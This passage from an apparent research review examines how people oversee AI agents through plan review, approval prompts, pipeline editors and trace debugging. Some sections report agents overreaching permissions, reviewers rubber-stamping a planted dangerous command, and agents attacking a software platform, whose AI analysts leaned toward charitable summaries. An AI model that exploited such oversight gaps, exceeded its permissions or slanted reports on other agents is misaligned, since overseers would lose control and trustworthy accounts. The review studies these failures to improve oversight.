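These are ratings of perceived control. The logs show that participants made 28 edits to the 86 steps they completed and spent 34% of the session reading output, compared with 54% with chat. Feng and colleagues see this as a shift from passive reading to active steering, which is plausible, but participants may instead have been checking the output less. The study did not measure whether the output was correct or whether participants trusted it correctly. In a week-long follow-up with seven people, one participant had "more faith" that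 they were covering their field well, but nobody checked whether they were.

The follow-up suggests that people may become more selective with time. In the lab, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity. During the week, they kept more steps for themselves, especially those that required judgement. One participant often took over the last step because it involved the project's new idea, which they didn't trust the agent to handle.

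*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) combines editable plans with an agent that browses the web, writes code and handles files. The user must accept the plan before the agent starts, can take over the browser at any time, and must approve actions that might be irreversible. Twelve people, all with some knowledge of agents, used it for an hour to run three tasks at once. They rated its usability at about 75 out of 100, but only 42% wanted to use it frequently.

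Many participants edited the plan, usually to add a personal preference. Plan editing arguably suits this purpose better than finding errors, since users know their own preferences better than they know how the agent works. Four participants said that the agent followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it didn't include their changes. Mozannar and colleagues also often saw the agent do more in a step than the plan described.

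The interviews include some clear cases of misplaced trust. One participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site, which "kinda defeats the point", and then decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that it had found only five of six recipes and thought that was good enough, which may have been a sensible use of their time. The study had 12 participants and no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how common either reaction is.

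The paper's most impressive performance figure comes from a test with a simulated user, not with people. On 162 questions, the agent's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when it had help from another language model with access to a human-written plan for each question. This simulated user also supplied the final answer itself in 18% of cases. The result shows that a well-informed helper can improve an agent's work, but it doesn't show that ordinary users would be well informed.

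### What people do with approval prompts

Many agents also ask for approval of individual actions, such as running a command or changing a file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that this kind of oversight is "already showing strain" and lists reviewing plans before execution as one alternative.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses usage data to show how people's habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch this off. Newer users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

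Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. The most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), which offers some support for this interpretation. But the data don't show how many errors people missed, or whether they interrupted at the right moments. The figures also compare different people. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions had joined within the previous five months, so they were unusually heavy users and may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

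Frequent approval isn't good evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action, for example because it showed a command that runs a script but not what the script would do. Because the study covered only incidents in which something went wrong, it can't show how often approval works.

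Two experiments measured performance by showing people actions they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed actions one by one approved 40% of those that went beyond what the agent should have done. Others wrote permission rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants analysed, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than one-by-one approval did, although only 16 of the 94 had written rules. Plan review may have the same weakness as advance rules, because it also asks people to decide before they have seen the particular action.

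Human reviewers did much worse in Anthropic's own experiment. The software blogger Willison (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and that, partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the normal prompts. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The blog Hyrax adds that refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The two experiments' results may differ partly because participants in the permission study each faced seven overreaching actions, which gave them more reason to be on guard. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in its result, because it was arguing for auto mode, in which software decides which actions to block. The company says auto mode would have stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. Willison finds it plausible that auto mode is safer than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation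 of Anthropic's security claims.

People may be more careful with plans than with individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Hyrax reports second-hand that they reject 39% of plans. But most prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval, so the two rates would differ even if people read both with equal care. If the 39% figure is right, developers working on their own code are much more critical of plans than the participants in He and colleagues' study were. A high rejection rate doesn't show that their trust is calibrated, though, because a developer may reject a sound plan after changing their mind about what they want, and still accept a flawed one that looks fine.

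## Can people build pipelines of their own?

People with some experience of prompting or programming can usually build a working pipeline of a few steps within an hour, if they have a visual editor and someone to help them. The editors also save time. There is much less evidence that the editors make pipelines more correct, or that people understand the pipelines a model drafts for them.

In most of the studies so far, researchers or a model divided the task into steps, and users had to make sense of them. People who build their own chain know what they wanted each step to do, but they have to choose the steps, put each output in a form the next step can use, and foresee how an early error will affect later steps.

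### When a step returns a paragraph instead of a list

Matching formats sounds like a detail, but a mismatch can spoil a chain without producing an error message. In the chain for Alex's feedback, for instance, the code after the split step relies on a numbered list. Suppose the builder finds the list too blunt and changes the split step's instruction to "Describe Alex's problems in a friendly way." The model might now write a sentence instead of a list:

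| Stage | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split | 1) Too much text 2) No clear structure 3) Does not engage with audience | "Alex's slides are rather full, his talk wanders a little and he could involve the audience more." |
| Code that separates the items | Three items | One item, containing the whole sentence |
| Suggest | Three calls, with suggestions for each problem | One call, with suggestions about the slides only |
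| Compose | A paragraph with advice on all three problems | A paragraph with advice on the slides only |

The final paragraph may read well. A builder who sees only that paragraph will probably blame the compose step, which wrote it, and waste time rewording that step's prompt. With the intermediate results on the screen, the builder can see one item where there should be three. They still have to know that the code looks for numbers, but they are looking in the right place, and asking for a numbered list again will fix the chain.

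*PromptChainer* identifies changes in the form of a model's output as a particular difficulty of building with language models. In ordinary software, a function that returns a list will keep doing so until a programmer changes it, but a model's output can change form because someone reworded the prompt for an unrelated reason.

### Four people and their chains

The researchers learned about such difficulties by working with two software engineers and three designers for three months, and then built an editor to address them. It displays a chain as boxes joined by lines, and users can click a box to edit its prompt. Ready-made helper steps do common conversions, such as splitting a numbered list. The editor also offers example chains whose prompts produce output these helpers can read.

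Users can test a single step on a made-up input, or run the whole chain and read the output of every step. They can also pause the chain, correct one output by hand and let the remaining steps continue, which shows whether the later steps work when their input is good.

Three designers and a developer, all from Google, tried the editor. Each had chosen a task and drafted the prompts beforehand, so the hour-long session mainly tested whether they could assemble the prompts into a chain. All four succeeded, and their chains averaged 5.5 boxes, including the helper steps. The chains included a music chatbot and a story writer.

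The person who built the story-writing chain ran into an error that passed between steps. The chain wrote an outline, turned each point into a paragraph and joined the paragraphs. The builder wanted the story to finish with "The End", so they made that the last point of the outline. The next step treated it like any other point and wrote a paragraph that read "The End The End The End." The outline was correctly formatted as a list, but one item wasn't part of the plot. The builder removed that item and, with some help from the researcher, added code that put "The End" at the end of the finished story.

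The same story had another fault. The main character, Morris, hated eating flies at the beginning but seemed to enjoy them at the end. The chain wrote each paragraph in a separate call, so the later paragraphs didn't take the earlier ones into account. This fault would have been harder to find by checking one step at a time, because each paragraph could look fine on its own.

Most participants had already spent a fair amount of time on their prompts, but revised them once they saw how the steps affected each other. This suggests that building a chain teaches people something about it. But *PromptChainer* did not compare its tool with another or score the results, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have picked tasks that were easy to divide.

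### Faster than Python, but not more accurate

A larger study compared a visual editor with ordinary programming. *Prompt Sapper* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies with 30 participants in total, but only the first, with 18 people, measured speed and correctness. Those 18 people were aged 18 to 25, most were studying computing, and all had learned some Python.

Everyone built three similar applications, each with a different tool: Python, a version of the editor with blocks that snap together, and a full version with an added "design view", in which a language model can draft the steps from a description. One application was a question-answering service, which participants extended in four parts. These are the average times in seconds:

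| Part of the task | Python | Blocks only | Blocks and design view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer a question with one model call | 475 | 211 | 156 |
| Handle two kinds of question differently | 575 | 486 | 530 |
| Keep answering until the user stops | 509 | 382 | 360 |
| Store the conversation and have another model summarise it | 808 | 672 | 644 |
| Total | 2,366 | 1,751 | 1,689 |

Participants finished 29% faster overall with the full editor than with Python (p = 0.0004). Nearly half of the time saved came from the first part, which hardly involves a pipeline. Participants using Python spent a long time finding out how to call the models, partly because two of the models required different names for the prompt. The editor handled this automatically. On the second part, the first to require a branching program, the editor saved only 45 seconds.

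Correctness did not differ significantly between Python and the full editor (p = 0.59). Cheng and colleagues don't give the scores, so we can't judge how large a difference the study might have missed. They also gave participants test cases and a written outline of the general approach. The study therefore shows that people can build a pipeline faster with blocks when given an outline, but it provides little evidence about whether they can work out the steps themselves.

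The other two studies involved the same 12 students and had no baseline. In one, a model asked questions to help the students clarify what they wanted to build, and they rated its usefulness at least 4 out of 5 in over 70% of sessions. In the other, a model drafted chains for 24 tasks. Eighteen of the drafts ran immediately, and the other six needed small changes to their prompts. But a chain can run and still do the wrong thing, and most of the students said the drafts needed some adjustment, such as an extra step.

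### Comparing prompts and models

A builder also has to choose a prompt and a model for each step, and one good output may be luck. *ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) presents an editor for testing many combinations of prompts and models at once. Users write a prompt template with blanks for the parts that vary, and the software fills the blanks with every combination of values.

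Templates can also go inside other templates. For example, a user might fill the instruction blank with two templates, "Make this email more polite: {email}" and "Rewrite this email for a client: {email}". With four emails, this gives eight prompts. If the user sends each prompt to three models and asks each model for two responses, there are 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 responses to compare. The editor displays them side by side, and users can add a rule that scores them and a chart of the scores.

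In the laboratory study, 21 people first chose a model for making emails sound more professional. They all saw the same responses, but eight chose PaLM 2, seven chose GPT-4 and six chose Claude 2. One person liked PaLM 2 because its emails were long, while another rejected it for the same reason. The researchers had also asked for a response that contained only the email, because Claude 2 tended to add explanations. Some participants preferred Claude 2 anyway, and a few of them thought the explanations would be useful.

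The task had no correct answer, so this disagreement isn't necessarily a failure, but the study also can't show whether side-by-side comparison helps people choose better. Charts changed some participants' minds. One noticed from a chart of response lengths that a prompt they had rejected gave more consistent results, and wanted to combine it with their favourite. But 13 of the 21 participants made only small changes to the prompt they had been given, so they were comparing close variants.

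Many participants also had trouble going beyond a few informal trials when exploring their own ideas, and about half never set up a systematic test. One experienced Python programmer built an elaborate evaluation but ran it on only one prompt. The most common conceptual problem was understanding the blanks in templates, and this seemed to depend more on programming experience than on AI experience. Researchers were available to help throughout, so people working alone would probably have more trouble.

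Arawjo and colleagues also interviewed eight people who had found the software themselves, six of whom used its interface for their own work. Five interviewees were building pipelines to process data, a use the researchers hadn't expected. One of these pipelines cleaned a column in a table. Some interviewees wanted a step that joins several outputs, and one was copying outputs by hand because the software didn't have one. Another needed a later step to use a value from an earlier one and didn't know the software could already do this.

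Two of the interviewees concluded that the models they had tried weren't good enough for the job. This is a useful result that counting finished pipelines would miss. However, people who found the software unhelpful were less likely to be interviewed.

### Letting a model do some of the building

Newer tools leave more of the construction to a model. *InstructPipe* (2023) drafts a whole pipeline from a written instruction, and the user then corrects it in a visual editor. *FlowForge* (2025) suggests several ways to divide a task and assign agents to the parts. In *ALLOY* (2025), users carry out a task in their browser, and a model turns the recorded actions into editable steps. *TaskArtisan* (Chen and Pavel, 2026) lets the user divide the task. The user describes or sketches each part, has a model write it, and joins the parts with arrows.

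| Study | Baseline | Speed | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *InstructPipe*, 16 people | Building by hand | Median 204 seconds, against 305 | No comparable measure |
| *FlowForge*, 9 people | LangGraph Studio, a visual editor | First workflow in 9.9 minutes, against 18.0 | Two people built nothing with the baseline |
| *ALLOY*, 12 people | Building by hand; a single prompt | No comparison | Satisfactory at the first attempt: 9 of 12, against 10 by hand and 7 with a single prompt |
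| Chen and Pavel, 12 people | Chat that can generate interfaces | 25.3 minutes, against 21.9 | 10 of 12 completed every step, against 7 |

The speed advantage in *InstructPipe* may be an underestimate, because the researchers gave many more hints to people building by hand. Those hints ensured that everyone could finish, so completion rates don't show which method is more reliable. Participants also made fewer changes to boxes and connections with InstructPipe, a median of 5 compared with 16 by hand. But they didn't find the work significantly less mentally demanding. One complained that unless the draft was almost perfect, they had to go through every step to debug it.

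The main gap in *FlowForge* is its evidence on quality. Participants built more varied workflows with the tool. In 27 of their 35 agent arrangements, agents reviewed, supervised, duplicated or discussed work, while with the baseline participants always used single agents. But more varied workflows aren't necessarily better. When the researchers tried the tool on a storytelling task, neither more steps nor more agents consistently led to better stories.

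Chen and Pavel used the most informative measure of success, because participants had to produce specified recommendations, charts and analyses for imaginary students. With only 12 people, the lead of 10 to 7 could easily be chance. The trade-off in time is clearer. Participants took 7.1 minutes longer to set up the analysis with a pipeline than with chat, but saved a total of 3.5 minutes when they repeated it for two more students. At that rate, they would need about four repetitions to recover the extra time, so a pipeline isn't worth building for a task that someone will do only once.

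A software engineer in the same study ran into a format mismatch when he wanted a table comparing careers. The part that made the table couldn't read the list of careers it received. He could see where the problem was, but not how to fix it. He reworded the prompt several times, then deleted the part and made a new one. People who didn't program also found it difficult to divide the work, and one said she had to "think like a software engineer".

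### Do people understand a pipeline that a model drafted?

None of the studies reviewed here tests whether people understand a drafted pipeline as well as one they built by hand. *ALLOY* comes closest, since its participants used both kinds. They rated the drafted workflows 6.5 out of 7 for being understandable, but that question covered only the full system, so there is no rating for the hand-built ones.

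The rating also doesn't show that participants could have predicted what a workflow would do. The tool draws arrows to show which steps depend on which, but each step can read the history of all earlier steps when the workflow runs. A user who relies on the arrows could therefore wrongly expect a step to be unaffected by an earlier one.

Cheng and colleagues compared versions of the editor with and without the design view, which includes steps drafted by a model. Adding the design view made no significant difference to speed, correctness or usability ratings. But many participants used it to edit the steps themselves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model's drafting. It also didn't measure understanding.

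One participant in the *InstructPipe* study called the drafted pipeline "a super speedy tutorial" because it showed them which components existed. Another preferred to work things out for themselves because they wanted to understand what was going on. Both reactions are plausible, since a draft can teach people about steps they wouldn't have thought of but also lets them skip decisions that would have made them think about how the steps fit together.

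Building a pipeline by hand doesn't guarantee understanding either, as the story with three copies of "The End" shows. A fair test would have some people build a pipeline by hand and others start from a model's draft, then ask both groups to predict what would happen if, for example, a step returned a paragraph instead of a list. The finished pipelines would have to be equally complex. Otherwise, people might do worse with the drafts simply because the model had added more steps.

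## Can people find and repair the faulty step in a long run?

People can often work out what went wrong in a recorded run if the display is readable and the log is short, but repairing the run is harder. In one study, people tried to repair runs in which a team of agents had failed. Only two of eight participants got the right answer, even though the researchers had given them a list of the errors. Developers who repaired their own pipelines did much better.

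Unlike plan approval, this kind of auditing begins after the agents have acted. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides the work into recording the run, attributing the failure to a component or step, and turning the diagnosis into a fix. The record, usually called a log or trace, contains the model calls, the messages between agents, and the tool results. The auditor looks through it for the first error that decided the outcome, changes that step, and reruns everything after it.

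### An error that surfaces three steps later

Suppose someone asks a team of agents how much an office spent on paper in 2025, and the log looks like this:

| Step | Agent | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Planner | Asks the file agent to open the office's spending records |
| 2 | File agent | Opens the file for 2024 and replies "Spending records open" |
| 3 | Planner | Asks the coder for total spending on paper in 2025 |
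| 4 | Coder | Writes a program that adds up the rows dated 2025 and labelled "paper" |
| 5 | Executor | Runs the program and gets "Error: no matching rows" |
| 6 | Coder | Removes the condition on the date |
| 7 | Executor | Runs the new program and gets 1,840 |
| 8 | Planner | Answers that the office spent £1,840 on paper in 2025 |

The first visible failure is at step 5, where the program found no rows because the file agent had opened the wrong year's records. The program itself is correct. Someone who searches the log for "Error" will probably start rewriting the program, as the coder did, but no rewrite can help while the 2024 file is open. Step 6 then removes the only sign of the mistake, so the last two steps look fine.

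Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a definition of the error to look for. Let τ be the record of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace the action of agent i at step t with a correct one, keep all the earlier steps, and adjust the later ones to follow from the correction. Call the result τ′. The error at step t is decisive if

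Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the example, opening the 2025 file at step 2 would have led to the right answer. The coder could also have corrected the mistake at step 6 by checking which file was open. Both errors are decisive, so the cause is the one at step 2.

But the planner arguably should have asked for the 2025 records, which would make step 1 the cause. The definition doesn't settle whether a vague instruction is a mistake, and the answer determines whether the developer should change the planner or the file agent.

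The definition also assumes that the later steps go well once the error is corrected. In a real rerun, the agents may respond to the correction with a new mistake, so an auditor can find and fix the decisive error and still get a wrong answer.

### Diagnosing two failed runs

Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested both diagnosis and repair. They first interviewed five developers at Microsoft, who had been saving everything their agents wrote to a single text file and reading it afterwards. To test a fix, the developers had to restart the whole job and wait for the agents to reach the point where the error had occurred, and it might not recur.

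AGDebugger, a research tool, displays agents' messages in order and saves each agent's state before every message. A user can edit an earlier message and restart the agents from that point. The tool keeps the original run and shows the new one beside it as a branch. The restored state is only approximate. For an agent that browses the web, the tool saves the page address and scroll position, but not the page's full state. It also can't undo actions in the outside world, such as sending an email.

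The study used a team of five agents. An orchestrator planned the work and gave instructions, and the others browsed the web, read files, wrote code and ran it. The researchers chose two questions that this team consistently got wrong. One was how many at bats (turns at batting) the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that season. The other was which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The two logs contained 71 messages (6,368 words) and 90 messages (7,230 words).

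Six participants with experience of language models diagnosed both runs. Each used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version, without resets or the overview of branches, for the other. They had 15 minutes per run and knew the correct answer.

Participants read for about 10 minutes on average before they tried any edits. This is the study's closest measure of how long they took to find errors, although someone may find an error and keep reading, or start editing on a hunch. Reading either log in full would take roughly half an hour at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, so participants must have skimmed.

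Together, participants identified four main errors in the baseball run and three in the other. The baseball errors included the web agent misreading a table of statistics and the orchestrator giving instructions that were too general and left out necessary steps, such as sorting the table first. The agents also tended to fall back on a famous player from the team instead of finding the right one. Participants listed errors and possible fixes but didn't have to name a single decisive step, so we don't know whether they would have agreed on one.

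Epperson and colleagues judged the error descriptions equally good with both versions of the tool, though they give no scores. Five of the six participants preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit messages and rerun the agents. With only six participants, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in diagnosis.

### Two successful repairs out of eight

Eight new participants then tried to steer the agents to the right answer. Each had 30 minutes with one of the two runs and a list of the errors that the first group had found, so this part mainly tested repair. Participants could edit messages, send new ones, or change an agent's settings, such as its standing instructions or the model it used. They made 24 edits to messages:

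| Kind of edit | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More specific instructions | 14 | Sort the table by walks and report the at bats in the first row |
| Simpler instructions | 5 | Ask only who had the most walks, and leave the at bats for later |
| A different plan | 5 | Suggest looking for a Python library of baseball statistics |

Two of the eight participants got the exact answer. One had told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other had told them to sort a table before returning results. Epperson and colleagues count the second edit as a simplification, but they give a very similar instruction as an example of a more specific edit. The categories evidently overlap, so the counts are only a rough guide to what people tried.

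The first of these repairs seems to have avoided the fault instead of correcting it. If the agents get the statistics from a program, they no longer need the web agent to read the table, but the web agent will still misread the next table it is given.

None of the eight participants changed an agent's settings, apparently because they worried about breaking something they didn't understand. Their edits to messages therefore fixed at most one run each. Epperson and colleagues suspect that people edit messages first because it is quicker, and would change the settings if they had more time.

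Participants still gave the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 on average. They said trying changes helped them understand what the agents were doing, but the study didn't test their understanding.

### Why the other edits failed

Some edits failed because participants didn't know how the agents worked. The web agent could carry out only one task per instruction, such as opening a page or clicking a button. Some participants told it to visit three websites and then report back, a sensible request that it couldn't fulfil. In ordinary software, a function rejects input of the wrong type, but an agent accepts any text, so nothing warns the user that an instruction won't work.

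Participants also found it hard to tell whether an edit had worked. Models sometimes fail to follow edits even in short pipelines, and in a long run, dozens of other messages still reflect the old plan and can outweigh the edited one. After several attempts, one participant resorted to capital letters: "I JUST NEED THE LIST OF CITIES." Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning. Their edits plausibly worked because there was less earlier conversation to outweigh them, but two cases are weak evidence.

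Agents may also behave differently in a rerun even if nobody changes anything, so a user would have to run them several times both with and without an edit to find out whether it made the difference. The two successes probably weren't luck, since the team consistently failed on these questions without help. But one success doesn't show how reliably an edit works.

### Developers who repaired their own pipelines

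Reading traces led to much larger improvements at Ought, which developed the research assistant Elicit. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) used fixed pipelines to answer questions about scientific papers. They ran a pipeline on papers for which they had the correct answers, read the traces of the failures, improved the step responsible and repeated the process. Their trace viewer, ICE, shows the input and output of every call and can list all calls to the same step side by side.

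One pipeline described how well participants in a medical trial had stuck to their treatment. Its first step selected the most relevant paragraph from the trial's paper, and its second answered from that paragraph. In 51 errors, 80% of the total, the answer was that the paper didn't mention the subject when it did. The traces showed that all 51 came from the first step, which had selected a paragraph without the information. The second step's answer was correct for the paragraph it received.

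Reppert and colleagues then supplied the right paragraphs and left the answering step unchanged. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, which means selection errors had lowered it by 24 percentage points. Almost a quarter of the answers were still wrong even with perfect selection, so they worked on both steps.

These are the accuracies on test sets before and after the repairs:

| Task | Test answers | Before | After |
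| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether a medical trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Describe how well participants stuck to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The researchers repaired the pipelines themselves. They knew the pipelines well, had the correct answers and could take as long as they liked, unlike the participants who had 30 minutes with somebody else's agents. They could also change the pipelines permanently. Nobody tried to repair the same pipelines without the trace viewer, so the figures don't measure how much the viewer helped.

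The developers corrected one of their assumptions by reading the traces. They had added two ways of detecting a placebo, one that examined the groups in the trial and another that checked every paragraph. The traces showed that almost all of the improvement came from checking paragraphs. This led them to test whether a simple keyword search would be enough. It scored 94% on the first task, nearly as high as the repaired pipeline, but only 10% on describing the placebo.

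The first three gains may be somewhat inflated. The researchers diagnosed the same number of errors as there were on the test sets, such as 14 wrong answers out of 48, so they seem to have examined the test errors. If they did so before finishing the repairs, the test was easier than it should have been. The result for language-processing papers is more convincing because they reused a pipeline they had developed on medical trials.

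### Do summaries and diagrams help people find the fault?

Two studies from 2026 compared raw logs with displays designed for auditing. *AgentStepper* presents a debugger that uses a language model to summarize each event in a coding agent's run in one sentence, and shows how the agent's files changed after each action. Six students and doctoral candidates used it, and another six read the original logs in a code editor. Participants inspected finished runs, so the study didn't test the debugger's editing features.

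Each participant had 12 minutes to find a bug in one agent's program and 12 more to find a bug in a second agent's. With the raw logs, they succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts. With the debugger, they succeeded in 6 of 10, after the researchers excluded one person who already knew both agents. The difference is large, but the sample is tiny. The researchers report a significant result for both bugs, which is hard to reconcile with the success rates for each bug of one in six with the logs and three in five with the debugger. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for each bug.

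The debugger made little difference to how well people understood a run as a whole. In a third task, participants answered 14 questions about what an agent had done. The median score was 67% with the debugger and 64% with the logs.

One of the bugs helps explain why the debugger was more useful for finding faults. The agent called a tool to change some code, and the tool reported success without changing anything. Someone reading the log would see the success message and move on. The debugger recorded the actual state of the files, so its display of file changes showed that nothing had happened. A summary of the tool's message could have repeated the mistake.

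Developers seem aware of this risk. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. These users doubted the agents' summaries of their own work and preferred evidence of what the agents had done. The researchers therefore built VibeTrace, which draws a run as a branching diagram of recorded actions.

Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about what had happened in a run, where an error was or what had caused it. They were right 95% of the time with VibeTrace and 76% with the coding agent's own log display (p < 0.01), and averaged 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 99.7 with the log display. This is better evidence than the debugger study because there were 100 answers for each display. But the test was also easier, since each question covered only part of a run and participants chose from a list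 of answers, whereas a real auditor has to come up with the possible causes.

A case from the same paper shows that an auditor also has to decide which errors matter. An agent was supposed to compare two ways of building an interface and present the results as a web page, but the page never appeared. The diagram marked three errors in red. The first, a temporary limit on web searches, was harmless because later searches worked. The other two occurred because the agent lacked the tool for writing files. This was a fault in the agent's setup, so editing a single message would not have properly repaired it. The user learned the cause from the agent's closing summary, the kind of evidence that the interviewees had doubted.

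To make repairs last, VibeTrace also turns a user's corrections into written guidance for later tasks. With this guidance, the success rate on 20 programming tasks, each attempted five times, rose from 65% to 68%. That gain is small compared with the variation between runs. The corrections in this test came from an automated checker and a standard hint, not from people.

### Can software find the faulty step?

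Zhang and colleagues asked whether a language model could find the faulty step in place of a person. Their dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each of 184 failures, which took 84 hours of expert time, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial judgements and settled these by discussion.

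The researchers then had GPT-4o find the same steps in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through the log step by step until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the error. These are averages over two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
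| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

When the model read the whole log, it was much better than chance at naming the agent at fault, but even the best method for finding the faulty step barely beat guessing. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the exact step fell to nearly zero. An approximate location may often be enough, since a person can read the surrounding steps. On logs from the more carefully designed of the two kinds of system, the model named a step within five of the right one in 43% of cases when it read the whole log.

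Zhang and colleagues' study can't show whether people are better than models at finding the faulty step, because it didn't measure human accuracy. It used the experts' judgements as the correct answers, so the experts couldn't score below 100%. A fair comparison would give new readers and a model the same logs and the same time limit. The other studies don't provide this comparison, because they measured people on different runs and with different questions. The participants who found 2 of 12 bugs in raw logs show that people aren't reliable either, at least when they are in a hurry and didn't build the agent.

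The experts' answers are also somewhat uncertain, because they judged only by reading which correction would have saved the run, while the definition depends on what would happen if someone made the correction. Rerunning the systems with the proposed corrections would have tested those judgements, though the reruns might have failed for other reasons.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but the newer reasoning models Zhang and colleagues tried, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not consistently do better. *AgentGUI* (2026) cites a similar result from TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, on which leading models located only a small fraction of the errors. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists more recent benchmarks for coding and research agents, which researchers can use to test whether current models have improved.

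Attributions that are unreliable for individual runs can still be useful in aggregate. When Zhang and colleagues added up the results for one system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A developer could use these totals to decide which agent to work on first.

### Does inspection scale?

The people in these studies read logs of at most a hundred or so steps, and most of those logs came from a single run. The record of a real incident can be much longer. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. The record included over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The researchers had AI agents analyse most of it and pick out a small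 number of passages for people to read.

Reading 1,300 transcripts at 27 minutes each would take nearly 600 hours, even if they were as short as the logs in Who&When. Delegating the work to AI agents was therefore unavoidable, but it made the findings harder to check. METR reports that passages were difficult to interpret without a lot of context, that the AI agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and that some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. The AI agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, which could make their summaries too charitable.

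A better display of each transcript would make the passages selected by the software quicker to understand, but a reviewer who reads only those passages can't see what the software left out. To estimate how much it misses, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of the record, with enough of the surrounding transcript to make sense of it.

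## How much can these user studies prove?

The user studies provide fairly convincing evidence that people like editable pipelines, but much less convincing evidence that the pipelines help people understand or correct a model. Most favourable results are ratings from 12 to 20 people, and most comparisons are between whole interfaces that differ in several ways. Many studies also used models that are several generations old.

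### Ratings can favour the worse tool

Researchers also rely on ratings in studies of other AI systems. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reviewed 90 studies, 60 of which measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations raised the average rating that 128 participants gave their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, but this increase doesn't show whether they understood more.

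People can even prefer the tool that serves them worse. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, recommended an answer. It supported the answer with either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. These are the results for the 65 people who used both kinds of explanation:

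| | Pictures | Ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Most participants (63%) preferred the ingredient lists, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the pictures. In one case, the AI mistook churros for sweet potato fries, an error that is easy to see when photographs of fries appear next to the churros. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

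The ratings still correctly indicated that explanations helped. People who saw either kind of explanation found the AI more helpful than people who saw none, and they also answered more questions correctly (74% against 68%). But the ratings were wrong about which explanation was better for catching mistakes.

Prediction tests, the obvious alternative to ratings, can also miss important differences. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 people to predict the AI's decision from its explanation. Participants were right 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation, so the test did not reveal the difference in how well people caught mistakes. The researchers suspect that people study an explanation when they have to predict from it, but often skip it when making their own decisions. A prediction test shows what people can work out if they try, so researchers also need to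 test whether people notice errors in ordinary use.

Showing people how a model works can also make them worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple formula based on either two or eight features of each flat. Some people saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions.

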